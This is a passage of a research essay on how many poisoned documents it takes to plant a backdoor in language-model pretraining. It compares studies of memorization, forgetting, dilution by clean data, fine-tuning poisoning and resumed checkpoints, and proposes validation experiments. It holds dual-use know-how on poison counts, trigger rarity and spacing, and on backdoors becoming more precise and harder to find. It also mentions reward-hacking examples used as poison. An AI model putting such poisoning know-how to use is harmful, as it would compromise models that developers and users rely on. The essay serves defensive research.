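The pretraining runs up to 13 billion parameters do not settle whether clean text barely affects a backdoor or whether faster learning in larger models offsets the dilution. Research on how models memorize and forget ordinary text and a few simple mathematical models are relevant to this question.

### Why clean text might leave a backdoor alone

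Training corrects a model where its predictions are wrong. If the trigger almost never occurs in clean text, a backdoored model and a clean one make nearly the same predictions on that text, so the clean data gives training nothing to correct. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), a paper on classifiers for chemical compounds, puts this as an inequality. Take a clean classifier and add a rule that gives the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. Then, on clean data,

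error with the rule ≤ error without it + probability that the trigger is present and the attacker's answer is wrong.

If that probability is one in a billion, the backdoor adds at most one mistake per billion examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* makes the same point informally, saying that clean data can "push back" against a poisoned behaviour only if it is relevant to that behaviour, and that text without the trigger isn't.

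The argument depends on how rare the trigger is in clean text. A string that occurs naturally once per 100 billion tokens would appear two or three times in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model, but about 180 times in 18 trillion tokens. The clean examples contradicting the backdoor would then be nearly as numerous as 250 poisoned documents. So N* could stay constant for a trigger that never occurs in clean text but rise for one made of ordinary words.

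Larger models also learn more from each example. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues put benchmark questions into the training data and compared each model's accuracy on those questions with its accuracy on questions it had never seen. With four copies of each question in 7 billion tokens, the gap was 5 percentage points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Larger models also forget less, according to *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022).

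### Forgetting between exposures

A model can lose a behaviour that no clean example contradicts, because learning from other text changes the same parameters. When Bordt and colleagues kept 12 copies of each question and trained the 124-million-parameter model on more text, the gap shrank to 18 points at twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, and they could no longer detect it at 15 times the optimal amount. In another run, they inserted the questions only near the start, and training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text then removed the effect of even 144 copies.

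Part of this comes from weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an early update that survives to the end of training is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × ... × (1 − γₜλ),

with one factor for each later step. Bordt and colleagues used this product to estimate forgetting in models too large for them to train. They concluded that OLMo-7B, an open model, had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's Llama 3 405B the first 10%. The Llama figure rests on an assumed value of λ, and in their own small model forgetting ran faster than the formula. Still, losing the first tenth of an evenly spread poison would cost an attacker little, since about 11% more documents would replace it.

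How long a memory lasts relative to the length of the run matters more. The 250 poisoned documents were about 1 billion tokens apart in the 13-billion-parameter run, but would be 72 billion apart in a run of 18 trillion tokens. If every model forgot at the same rate per token, N* should eventually rise in proportion to the training data.

But larger models seem to forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues inserted test questions into partly trained OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then continued training on clean text. The larger model, with 5.9 times as many parameters, took 5.9 times as many tokens to follow the same forgetting curve. If that holds generally, forgetting depends on the number of clean tokens per parameter between one poisoned document and the next. With 250 poisoned documents in a Chinchilla-optimal run, that gap is 20 ÷ 250, or 0.08 tokens per parameter,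 at both 13 billion and 910 billion parameters. Forgetting would then leave N* constant at a fixed ratio of data to parameters, and raise it for developers who train on more data per parameter. This might explain the 2025 result, but the scaling rule comes from a single pair of models.

Bordt and colleagues also increased model size and data together, at the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. The table shows how many percentage points the leaked copies added to accuracy.

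| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Added by 4 copies | Added by 12 copies | Added by 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

With 4 or 12 copies, the effect grows with model size and then levels off. The gibberish backdoor followed a similar pattern, forming late in the smallest model and at about the same point in the two largest. The decline at 144 copies is mostly a ceiling effect, because every model answered at least 95% of those questions correctly and the larger models started from a higher baseline. Memorization of ordinary text can therefore also look nearly independent of scale when parameters and data grow together, even though changing either one alone has a clear effect.

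### Competition for capacity

A model has limited capacity, so it may not store information that makes up a tiny share of its training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the data or less, and began to learn them steadily only above about 30%. At a 20% share, the model's recall was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training.

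If backdoors behaved like this, the poison rate would matter rather than the poison count. The shares are relevant to poisoning despite their size, because 20% divided among 320,000 biographies is about 0.00006% each. That is less than half the 0.00016% that 250 poisoned documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter run, where the backdoor did form.

Gu and colleagues explain the cut-off by treating learning as a knapsack problem, in which the model's limited capacity goes to whatever reduces prediction error most. If the error on web text falls with capacity M as M^(−α), one more unit of capacity reduces that error by an amount proportional to M^(−1−α). The share of the training data at which other material becomes worth learning then falls at the same rate. In a Chinchilla-optimal run, the share made up by a fixed number of poisoned documents falls more slowly, as M^(−1). On this theory,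 a backdoor that a small model learns should be easier for a large model to learn, unless the developer greatly increases the data per parameter. The theory assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its capacity, which a real training run only approximates.

### Memorized text fades in a larger corpus

The strongest evidence that clean data dilutes what a model has learned comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), who built the open *Hubble* models to study memorization. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. They inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the data, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

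On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted text less well when the same number of copies appeared in the larger corpus. This tests dilution directly, because the model's size and the inserted text stayed the same while the clean text increased. Souly and colleagues saw little change in their backdoor when the data increased fourfold, which is close to the fivefold increase here, so the amount of added data can't explain why the two studies disagree.

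The result also weakens the argument that a backdoor survives because clean text never contradicts it. Some of the inserted biographies described invented people with random details, such as email addresses, that no clean text contradicts either. If more clean text can weaken a model's memory of those details, then a lack of contradiction isn't enough to protect a backdoor.

Dilution weakened the model's memorization but did not erase it. Wei and colleagues tested how well they could tell from the model's predictions which book passages it had been trained on, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the scores based on prediction error alone for passages from little-read books, in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

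| Copies in the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

Each 1,000-character passage was roughly 250 tokens, so 64 copies made up about 0.000003% of the corpus, close to the share that 250 poisoned documents would have in 18 trillion tokens. A model can evidently retain text that rare, although recognizing a passage is much easier than reciting it or changing behaviour because of it.

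Wei and colleagues go further and conclude that memorization depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Relative frequency matters, but so does model size, since the larger model memorized from fewer copies than the smaller one when both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens. Two corpus sizes are also too few to show how N* for plain text grows with the data. If it grew in proportion, five times as much text would require five times as many copies. If it grew as the square root, 2.2 times as many would be enough. At frontier scale, these growth rates would require very different numbers of copies.

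They tested timing with six more 1-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens with the insertions confined to one part of the run. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, earlier checkpoints showed that the model had learned them, but it had forgotten them by the end of training. Models memorized the insertions more strongly when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread evenly across the run.

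This is less of a problem for an attacker than it sounds, because the model read another 75 billion tokens, or 75 per parameter, after the first quarter without seeing the texts again. Poison spread evenly through a Chinchilla-optimal run returns every 0.08 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues found that their models remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training. *Memorization Without Overfitting* found that spaced repetition made almost no difference to how much a model retained in the end, so the benefit of spacing is uncertain. Neither result suggests that spacing weakens memorization at these intervals.

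### Whether backdoors and memorized passages follow different rules

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison because it planted leaked test questions and backdoors in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model was trained on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19. In Chinchilla-optimal training, a model of similar size had gained 16 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies. But a backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt worked, even in a version with 179 million parameters.

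The two backdoors in the experiment shared 235 million tokens of poison, about 0.11% of the data, while no single question appeared more than 144 times. Because these amounts are so unequal, the results are not good evidence that dilution weakens memorization but leaves backdoors intact.

There are reasons to expect learning a backdoor to differ from memorizing a passage. A model can learn a passage's many details only from copies of that passage, whereas all the poisoned documents for a backdoor teach the same rule, which is very simple for the gibberish backdoor. A trigger's rarity may also help. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that, among strings planted to measure memorization, the model most easily memorized those built from rare tokens. Bordt and colleagues had earlier warned that models might not forget random strings the way they forget test questions. But a rare trigger doesn't guarantee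 a strong backdoor, since the rare-string trigger in Hu and colleagues' agent experiments worked much less well than the ordinary one.

Differences in measurement could also explain some of the disagreement. With 250 documents, the gibberish backdoor usually exceeded its cut-off several times over, so a modest loss of strength would hardly show. Wei and colleagues measured memorization that was still increasing with each extra copy, which makes such a loss easy to see. The learning curves are evidence against this explanation, because the number of poisoned documents seen before the backdoor appeared also barely changed with the amount of clean data.

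A matched experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would choose a set of harmless target texts and insert each in one of three ways:

- as an ordinary passage, with no trigger;
- after a trigger that never occurs in the clean data;
- after a trigger that also occurs in some clean documents, where normal text follows it.

All three groups would use the same number of copies, with the same length and spacing, and the researchers would measure the probability the model gives to the target text in each. They would train models of one size on, say, 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens. If forgetting drives dilution, the probability should fall together in all three groups as the corpus grows. If contradiction drives it, the probability should hold steady in the second group and fall in the third. A further set of texts, in which many different examples teach one simple rule, would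 show whether simplicity protects a backdoor. At 1 billion parameters, all three runs with one seed would take about 3.7 × 10^21 operations, less than a fifth of the largest run in the 2025 study.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, but every prompt included the same first name, which served as the trigger. With only these lists as training data, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written without the German instruction and for prompts without the name. With these included, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts containing the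 name and on none of the others.

Adding clean data strengthened the backdoor, and the longer training that came with it doesn't explain the effect. Training on the poison alone for as many steps still gave 0%, and 20 times as much poison gave at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% of them were poisoned and vanished when all of them were. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier and in models trained on examples of reward hacking, which means gaming a grading criterion without doing the task properly. In the reward-hacking models, clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%.

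Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and the trigger, so the data can't show which of them goes with the German behaviour. Let u be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and v the part it attributes to the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training chooses u and v to minimize

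n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q·n_c)u² + c·v².

The first term penalizes failure to fit the poison. The others penalize the model for attributing the behaviour to the task or to the trigger, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a is much smaller than c, because the task is a far larger feature of each example than a single name, so a smaller adjustment is enough to fit the data through it. Solving for v gives

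v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, v is about 0.03, so the model associates the behaviour almost entirely with the task and the trigger has almost no effect. With 100,000 closely matched clean examples, v rises to 0.76, because the task now appears so often without the behaviour that the model no longer associates the two.

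As matched clean data becomes plentiful, the last term of the formula vanishes and v approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. This simple model of learning therefore implies a constant threshold count. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor formed, and clean data kept the backdoor tied to its trigger.

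The threshold N* is constant only if c is constant. In the regression, c is a fixed penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original. Weight decay in pretraining acts at every step, so its total effect may grow with the length of the run. If c grew in proportion to the training data, N* would too. The formula is therefore consistent with either a fixed count or a fixed percentage of poisoned documents, and experiments are needed to determine which assumption suits pretraining.

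There are other reasons not to assume that the strengthening effect carries over to pretraining. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and almost always trained only a small set of added parameters. Unrelated clean data did not produce the German backdoor. Adding clean data also weakened the backdoor again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. Pretraining falls well within that range, since a batch usually holds only a few million tokens. Yet the gibberish backdoor still formed in pretraining, so fine-tuning results are a poor guide to whether clean data strengthens or weakens a backdoor there.

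The study casts doubt on the common shortcut of testing poisoned examples without the clean data that normally surrounds them. A researcher who does this could find no effect and wrongly conclude that the examples are harmless.

### Damage to ordinary performance

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at predicting normal text, whether or not it plants a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied only this damage. They did not measure whether any backdoor worked, and they used higher poison rates than studies of attacks do. They pretrained pairs of models, one poisoned and one clean, and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly follows a power law:

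damage ≈ constant × (poison rate)^s.

The exponent s was usually not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This is surprising because Halder and colleagues prove that s should be 2 if everything varies smoothly. A fully trained model is at a minimum of its error, where a small change to its parameters raises the error only in proportion to the square of the change. They propose that a few rare but very influential training examples break the smoothness.

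To show how, they solve a simplified regression problem exactly. Each example in it informs the model about just one of many separate quantities, and the chance of an example with influence above some level u falls as u^(−k). The exponent then depends on which of two limits comes first:

| Order of the limits | Exponent s | If k = 2 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison becomes rare while data per quantity stays fixed | k/(k + 2) | 0.5 | 0.67 |
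| Data per quantity becomes plentiful first, then poison becomes rare | 2 − 2/k | 1 | 1.5 |

With fixed data per quantity, each quantity has only a few clean examples, so a single poisoned example can overwhelm them. The poison rate determines how many quantities this happens to. With plentiful data, every quantity gets some poison but also enough clean examples to outweigh it. When k is 2, halving the poison rate reduces the damage by 29% in the first case and by 50% in the second.

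These results don't predict N*, but they suggest why arguments about dilution can be wrong. In the regression problem, more clean data helps because it gives information about every quantity the model has to learn. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is more like a quantity that clean examples give no information about, however many there are. The analogy is loose because language models don't learn each pattern separately.

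The power law also suggests that a developer can't rely on a model's overall quality to reveal a small amount of poison. A fixed number of poisoned documents should do less damage to performance on clean text as the corpus grows, unless larger models are much more sensitive to poison. But the backdoor could stay just as strong.

### What deployed models can add

Deployed models are the only ones trained at frontier scale, so it would help to know what rare text they retain. Some benchmark creators put a canary in their files, a unique string that lets developers find and remove the benchmark from their training data. If a deployed model can recite a canary, a rare string can survive a full training run, including post-training. But outsiders can't tell how rare the string was, because copies of a benchmark spread through code repositories, papers and forum posts, and developers filter out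 an unknown number of them. A recited canary could have appeared 20 times or 20,000 times, so reciting it doesn't show whether the threshold is constant or grows with the data. A failure to recite is also inconclusive, because the developer may have removed every copy or trained the model not to reproduce such strings.

Leaked test questions raise the same difficulty. Bordt and colleagues cite Meta's estimate that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores by up to 8 percentage points on one benchmark and up to 14 on another, and OpenAI's conclusion that it had very little effect on GPT-4's reported results. The two companies' models may differ in how much they retain, or in how often the questions appeared in their training data. Wei and colleagues add that a model may reproduce a sentence because it is easy to predict rather than because the training data repeated it.

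Large open models with known insertions avoid this problem. *Apertus* (2025) is a pair of open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their developers planted texts a known number of times, and the models recalled passages that appeared up to 128 times no better than unseen ones. Dilution may not be the reason, because the developers used a training method meant to prevent recitation. It leaves a small fraction of tokens out of the training signal so that the model never learns a passage in full. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model with standard training recited most test passages almost perfectly after 128 exposures, and one trained with this method did not.

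The *Apertus* developers also planted 50 harmless conversations, twice each, to see whether such behaviours persist through post-training. Each behaviour therefore appeared at most 100 times, and the gibberish backdoor failed at every model size with that many exposures. If the conversations had no effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold could still be either constant or rising with model size. Only a clear effect would be informative, because it would show that the threshold for that behaviour is at most 100 exposures in a model five times larger than any in the 2025 study.

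## Cheaper substitutes: resuming from a checkpoint and fine-tuning larger models

Researchers can plant a backdoor in a large model without training it from scratch. They can resume pretraining a partly trained model with poisoned text mixed in, or fine-tune a finished model on a small poisoned dataset. Either method takes a small fraction of the computation of a full run, so researchers could use it to test models well above 13 billion parameters. But it is hard to know whether a full run would require the same number of poisoned documents.

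### Resuming a training run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model that its developers saved partway through training. To resume the run faithfully, researchers load the parameters and the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts them. The optimizer keeps running averages of recent corrections, and a model restarted without these averages trains differently for a while. Researchers also match the original batch size, learning rate and mix of data. They then replace some of the clean text with poisoned text and test the model every few batches. Finally, they train it on clean text alone to see how long the backdoor lasts.

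Souly and colleagues resumed training from checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published their code, checkpoints and optimizer states. The original training run had 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 300 billion tokens. The backdoor makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. Researchers can measure this switch in a partly trained model, as they can with a backdoor that produces gibberish, but the switch requires the model to write sensible text after the trigger.

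One set of runs started from the halfway checkpoint and lasted 300 batches, with poison in 0.1% to 5% of the sequences. By the end, the models had trained on about 300 to 15,000 poisoned sequences. Models trained on the same number of poisoned sequences had similar attack success rates, even though a model at the lowest poison rate had trained on about 50 times as much text by that point as a model at the highest. This supports the fixed-count finding over a wider range of dilution than the fourfold range in the full runs.

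But even 0.1% is a very high rate, about one poisoned sequence per batch, or one every 2 million tokens. The 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter run were about 500 times further apart. The 300 batches are also only 0.2% of Pythia's training, which leaves little time for forgetting.

The model needed more poisoned sequences to learn the backdoor when half of the sequences in a batch were poisoned than when a tenth were. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, and each batch produces only one update however much poison it contains. An attacker would rarely get several poisoned documents into the same batch, so a researcher who concentrates the poison to save computation could overestimate how many poisoned documents an attacker needs.

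### Clean text before and after the poison

To test whether earlier clean training protects a model, the researchers resumed training from three checkpoints, at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches. The last model had been trained on about 298 billion tokens, four times as many as the first. All three were then trained on ten fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate, which Pythia's developers had used at the very end of training. Each learned the backdoor after about four batches. When each model kept its original learning rate instead, it needed roughly as many batches, but the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

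So the clean text a model has already trained on doesn't seem to make it harder to poison. This doesn't test dilution, because there was no clean text between the poisoned batches. Four batches also contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish backdoor. The density of the poison probably explains part of that gap, and the difference in behaviour may explain more, but the gap shows how far off a threshold taken directly from a resumed run could be.

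Clean text after the poison weakens the backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained the last of the three checkpoints on five poisoned batches, then finished Pythia's original schedule on clean text. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, so going from 100 to 1,000 lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. At first the model also switched language in response to strings that resembled the trigger, but clean training soon stopped this. The backdoor became slightly weaker and much more precise, which would make it harder to find. The poisoned model's scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's.

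A high success rate straight after poisoning is a poor guide to how long a backdoor lasts. In three other runs, the success rate started near 100% but then fell at different speeds depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean batches.

Souly and colleagues also simulated alignment training by fine-tuning the poisoned model on German questions with English answers. This brought attack success close to zero, whether or not they first trained the model to follow instructions. But these examples demonstrate the exact opposite of the backdoor's behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might not have any like them. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor, by contrast, often worked better after ordinary post-training.

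### Poison counts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that Souly and colleagues could test datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples and very little on the amount of clean data. They ran each configuration five times and reported the median.

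The experiment's design makes this result less surprising than it sounds. For every poisoned example, the researchers included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest was harmless instruction data, so the larger datasets added unrelated text but no more examples of when to refuse. This is good evidence that unrelated clean data barely weakens a backdoor. The experiment doesn't test what happens when the number of refusal examples grows while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed.

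The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo when it was fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. The attack needed more poisoned examples than it did on Llama to reach a high success rate on harmful requests. Nobody outside OpenAI can say why, because the company doesn't disclose the model's size or the fine-tuning method.

GPT-3.5-turbo also learned the language-switching backdoor. Its success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest, so the threshold does not grow in proportion to dataset size in this setting. It could still grow slowly. If it rose as D^0.1, where D is the dataset size, a hundredfold increase in data would multiply it by 1.6, which would fit within the interval from 50 to 90. Many configurations with 100,000 examples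 were also run only once.

Later studies found similarly stable counts over smaller ranges. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), where the poison teaches a model to agree to harmful requests, the threshold stayed near 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poison that makes a model reveal text from its fine-tuning data. With 100 poisoned examples, as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, the share of text recoverable almost word for word stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one setup and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another.

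The number of poisoned examples needed varies a lot between behaviours and models. Clarke and colleagues needed about 500 poisoned lists of numbers, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, before an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began to answer in German. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needed a few thousand. The optimizer also mattered, as Gemma never learned the behaviour when they replaced the usual one, AdamW, with a simpler one.

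The result can also depend on how researchers define success. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, with more than about 50 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo always agreed to the harmful request but then stopped without providing any harmful content. The threshold was therefore about 50 examples if agreeing counts as success, but the attack never worked if success requires harmful content.

These experiments also use far less text than pretraining. Even if each of the 100,000 examples had 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset would contain 100 million tokens, or 0.04% of what the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on. The experiments support the general idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but there is no reason to expect 50 or 90 poisoned documents to be enough in pretraining.

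### Larger models and fixed poison rates

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning above 13 billion parameters is from 2024. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught models to answer harmful questions, to show political bias, or, in the only backdoor of the three, to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a particular year.

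Earlier results on the effect of model size were mixed. Bowen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues, which tested models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In that study, one attack worked better on the two larger models, while another worked less well on the largest.

In the 2024 experiments, larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour on average. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers and political bias. For the backdoor, the trend was in the same direction but weaker, and chance alone would produce one that strong about 13% of the time. Among Google's Gemma 2 models, however, larger versions were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be due to distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or that the smallest Gemma 2 may be unusually easy to poison.

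The trend is weak evidence about N*, because every dataset was the same size. The lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, was also about 3,000 times the 0.00016% that worked at 13 billion parameters.

Bowen and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every model, whereas developers usually choose lower rates for larger models. The largest models may therefore have trained at an unusually high rate for their size, which could have made them look easier to poison than they would be in practice.

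*Thought-Transfer* (2026) found a similar trend in models that reason step by step before answering. Its attack succeeded 81% of the time in a 14-billion-parameter model and 60% in a 3-billion-parameter one. This is also evidence about susceptibility at a given dose, not about N*.

### The learning rate can matter more than the amount of data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo on the language-switching task at several learning rates, using a dataset of 1,000 examples. Reaching 80% success took 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, which was one-sixteenth of the highest. Changing the amount of data a hundredfold had less effect. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

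In the GPT-3.5-turbo results, the number of poisoned documents needed grew roughly as the square root of the factor by which the learning rate was reduced. If that held in pretraining, a model trained at a tenth of the rate would need about 3.5 times as many. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, since it comes from one small dataset, but an effect of that size could easily hide a trend with model size or be mistaken for one.

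The learning-rate schedule also matters. Souly and colleagues placed all of Llama's poisoned examples at the end of fine-tuning. With a constant learning rate, 100 of them were enough for the attack to succeed, but when the rate fell steadily to zero, the attack mostly failed because by then each example barely changed the model.

Those runs also complicate the finding that earlier clean training gives no protection. At a constant learning rate, backdooring Llama at the end of fine-tuning took more poisoned examples after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. Just 20 poisoned examples had some backdoor effect when they came first but none when they came last. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The Pythia checkpoints showed no such pattern, so whether earlier clean training matters may depend on the type of training.

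### Why a resumed run could give the wrong threshold

A resumed run differs from a full one in several ways, which don't all shift the threshold in the same direction. The threshold may come out too low if the poison is concentrated in a short window, because the model has less time to forget between exposures, or if the model is tested immediately afterwards. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that a model becomes much better at predicting a batch of text right after training on it, then loses much of that improvement. The Hubble models also remembered inserted text best when it came late in training.

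Other shortcuts may make the threshold look too high. Putting several poisoned documents in each batch wastes some of them, and a late checkpoint has a low learning rate, so each document changes the model less. A researcher could raise the rate, but the run would then no longer match the training conditions of the model it is supposed to represent.

Resumed runs usually skip early training. The earliest Pythia checkpoint used was a quarter of the way through training, and in a full run with randomly scattered poison, about a quarter of the poisoned documents would have appeared before that point. Nobody knows whether those early documents contribute much to the final backdoor. The learning rate is usually high early on, which should help the attack, but the model also has the most time to forget those documents.

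These errors might cancel out in a 7-billion-parameter model but not in one ten times larger, so agreement at a single size is not enough to justify using the method at larger sizes.

### How to validate the method

Researchers should compare full and resumed training at several model sizes where they have enough compute for both, such as 600 million, 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. At each size, they would train a clean model and save complete checkpoints at, say, 5%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. They would then resume training from each checkpoint with a fixed number of poisoned documents, and compare the results with models that received the same documents throughout a full run.

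The useful quantity is the ratio

r = N* in resumed runs ÷ N* in full runs.

The ratio r doesn't have to equal 1. If r is about 0.5 at all three sizes, a researcher can double the threshold from a resumed run and get a reasonable estimate. If r falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.4 as models grow, the method will create a false downward trend, and using it at 70 billion parameters would be unwise. An r that stays steady over a twelvefold range of sizes could still change beyond that range, but it would be much better evidence than exists now.

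The poison counts need to be closer together than in the 2025 study. With only 100 and 250 documents, the thresholds from the two methods could differ by a factor of more than two and still appear to agree. Counts of 100, 125, 160, 200 and 250 would narrow this to about 25 or 30%. The researchers should also vary the spacing between poisoned documents, since the main purpose of a resumed run is to fit the poison into less text. If the threshold is the same when poisoned documents are 10 million tokens apart as when they are 100 million apart, it is more plausible that wider gaps don't matter either.

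The resumed runs should reproduce known differences between full runs, such as the weaker gibberish backdoor in the smallest model with 250 documents, as well as cases where the full runs show no change. If only the no-change cases were checked, a method that is insensitive to everything would pass. Changing the learning rate or the number of tokens per parameter would be another good test, if the change shifts the threshold in full runs.

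Testing five counts of poisoned documents with three seeds at each of the three model sizes would require 45 full training runs, or about 9.6 × 10^22 operations. That is nearly five times as many operations as the largest run of the 2025 study used, and the 7-billion-parameter models account for over 90% of the total. Resumed runs that each cover 5% of training would add about 5% to the total for each combination of checkpoint and spacing.

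Bordt and Pawelczyk's approach could reduce the number of full training runs. They ran ten experiments inside a single training run, after using short resumed runs to check whether the experiments would interfere with each other, and found negligible interference. Here, one model could carry five triggers, each with a different poison count, so nine full runs would replace 45. The triggers would need to lead to clearly different behaviours, since a model that has learned to produce gibberish after one trigger may more easily learn to do it after another. The pairing of behaviours with poison counts would then need to rotate between runs, or the effects of the two could not be separated.

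Open models with early checkpoints could help researchers study the early part of training, which resumed runs usually miss. *Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints* describes a 1-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, saved every 1,000 batches from the start of training to batch 37,000. For later stages, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) lists several model families with frequent checkpoints, including OLMo 2 up to 13 billion parameters and Pythia up to 12 billion.

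### Open models above 13 billion parameters

If the method passes, researchers will need checkpoints from larger models. Resuming training exactly requires the parameters, the optimizer's state, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the training data. Few developers publish all four. *SwaFlow* (2026) released 386 training states that include them, but only for models of at most 3 billion parameters. These states omit the state of the random-number generator, so a resumed run gets different random noise from the original. That shouldn't bias a poisoning experiment, but it is another reason to use several seeds.

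The best candidates above 13 billion parameters are Ai2's two 32-billion-parameter models.

| Model | Main pretraining data | Intermediate checkpoints | Optimizer state | Access to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 trillion tokens | at least every 1,000 batches | supported by the checkpoint format | published |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5 trillion tokens | published | supported by the checkpoint format | published |
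| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion tokens | published | not listed on the model card | scripts to rebuild it |

Ai2's *OLMo* page links to checkpoints for OLMo 2 in the format of its own training library. According to Ai2, that library can save the model and the optimizer's state together and reload them on a different number of processors. A team would still have to confirm that the checkpoint it wants contains both. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* reports that the newer family comes with its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry names the public datasets.

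Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 2 32B* puts the full training run at 1.3 × 10^24 operations, about 65 times the largest run of the 2025 study. Resuming it for 60 billion tokens, or 1% of its pretraining, would take about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. If 250 documents of the same length as in the 2025 study were spread through those tokens, they would be an average of 240 million tokens apart and make up 0.0007% of the text. That poison rate is about four times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter run, and far closer to realistic conditions than the rates in the Pythia experiments.

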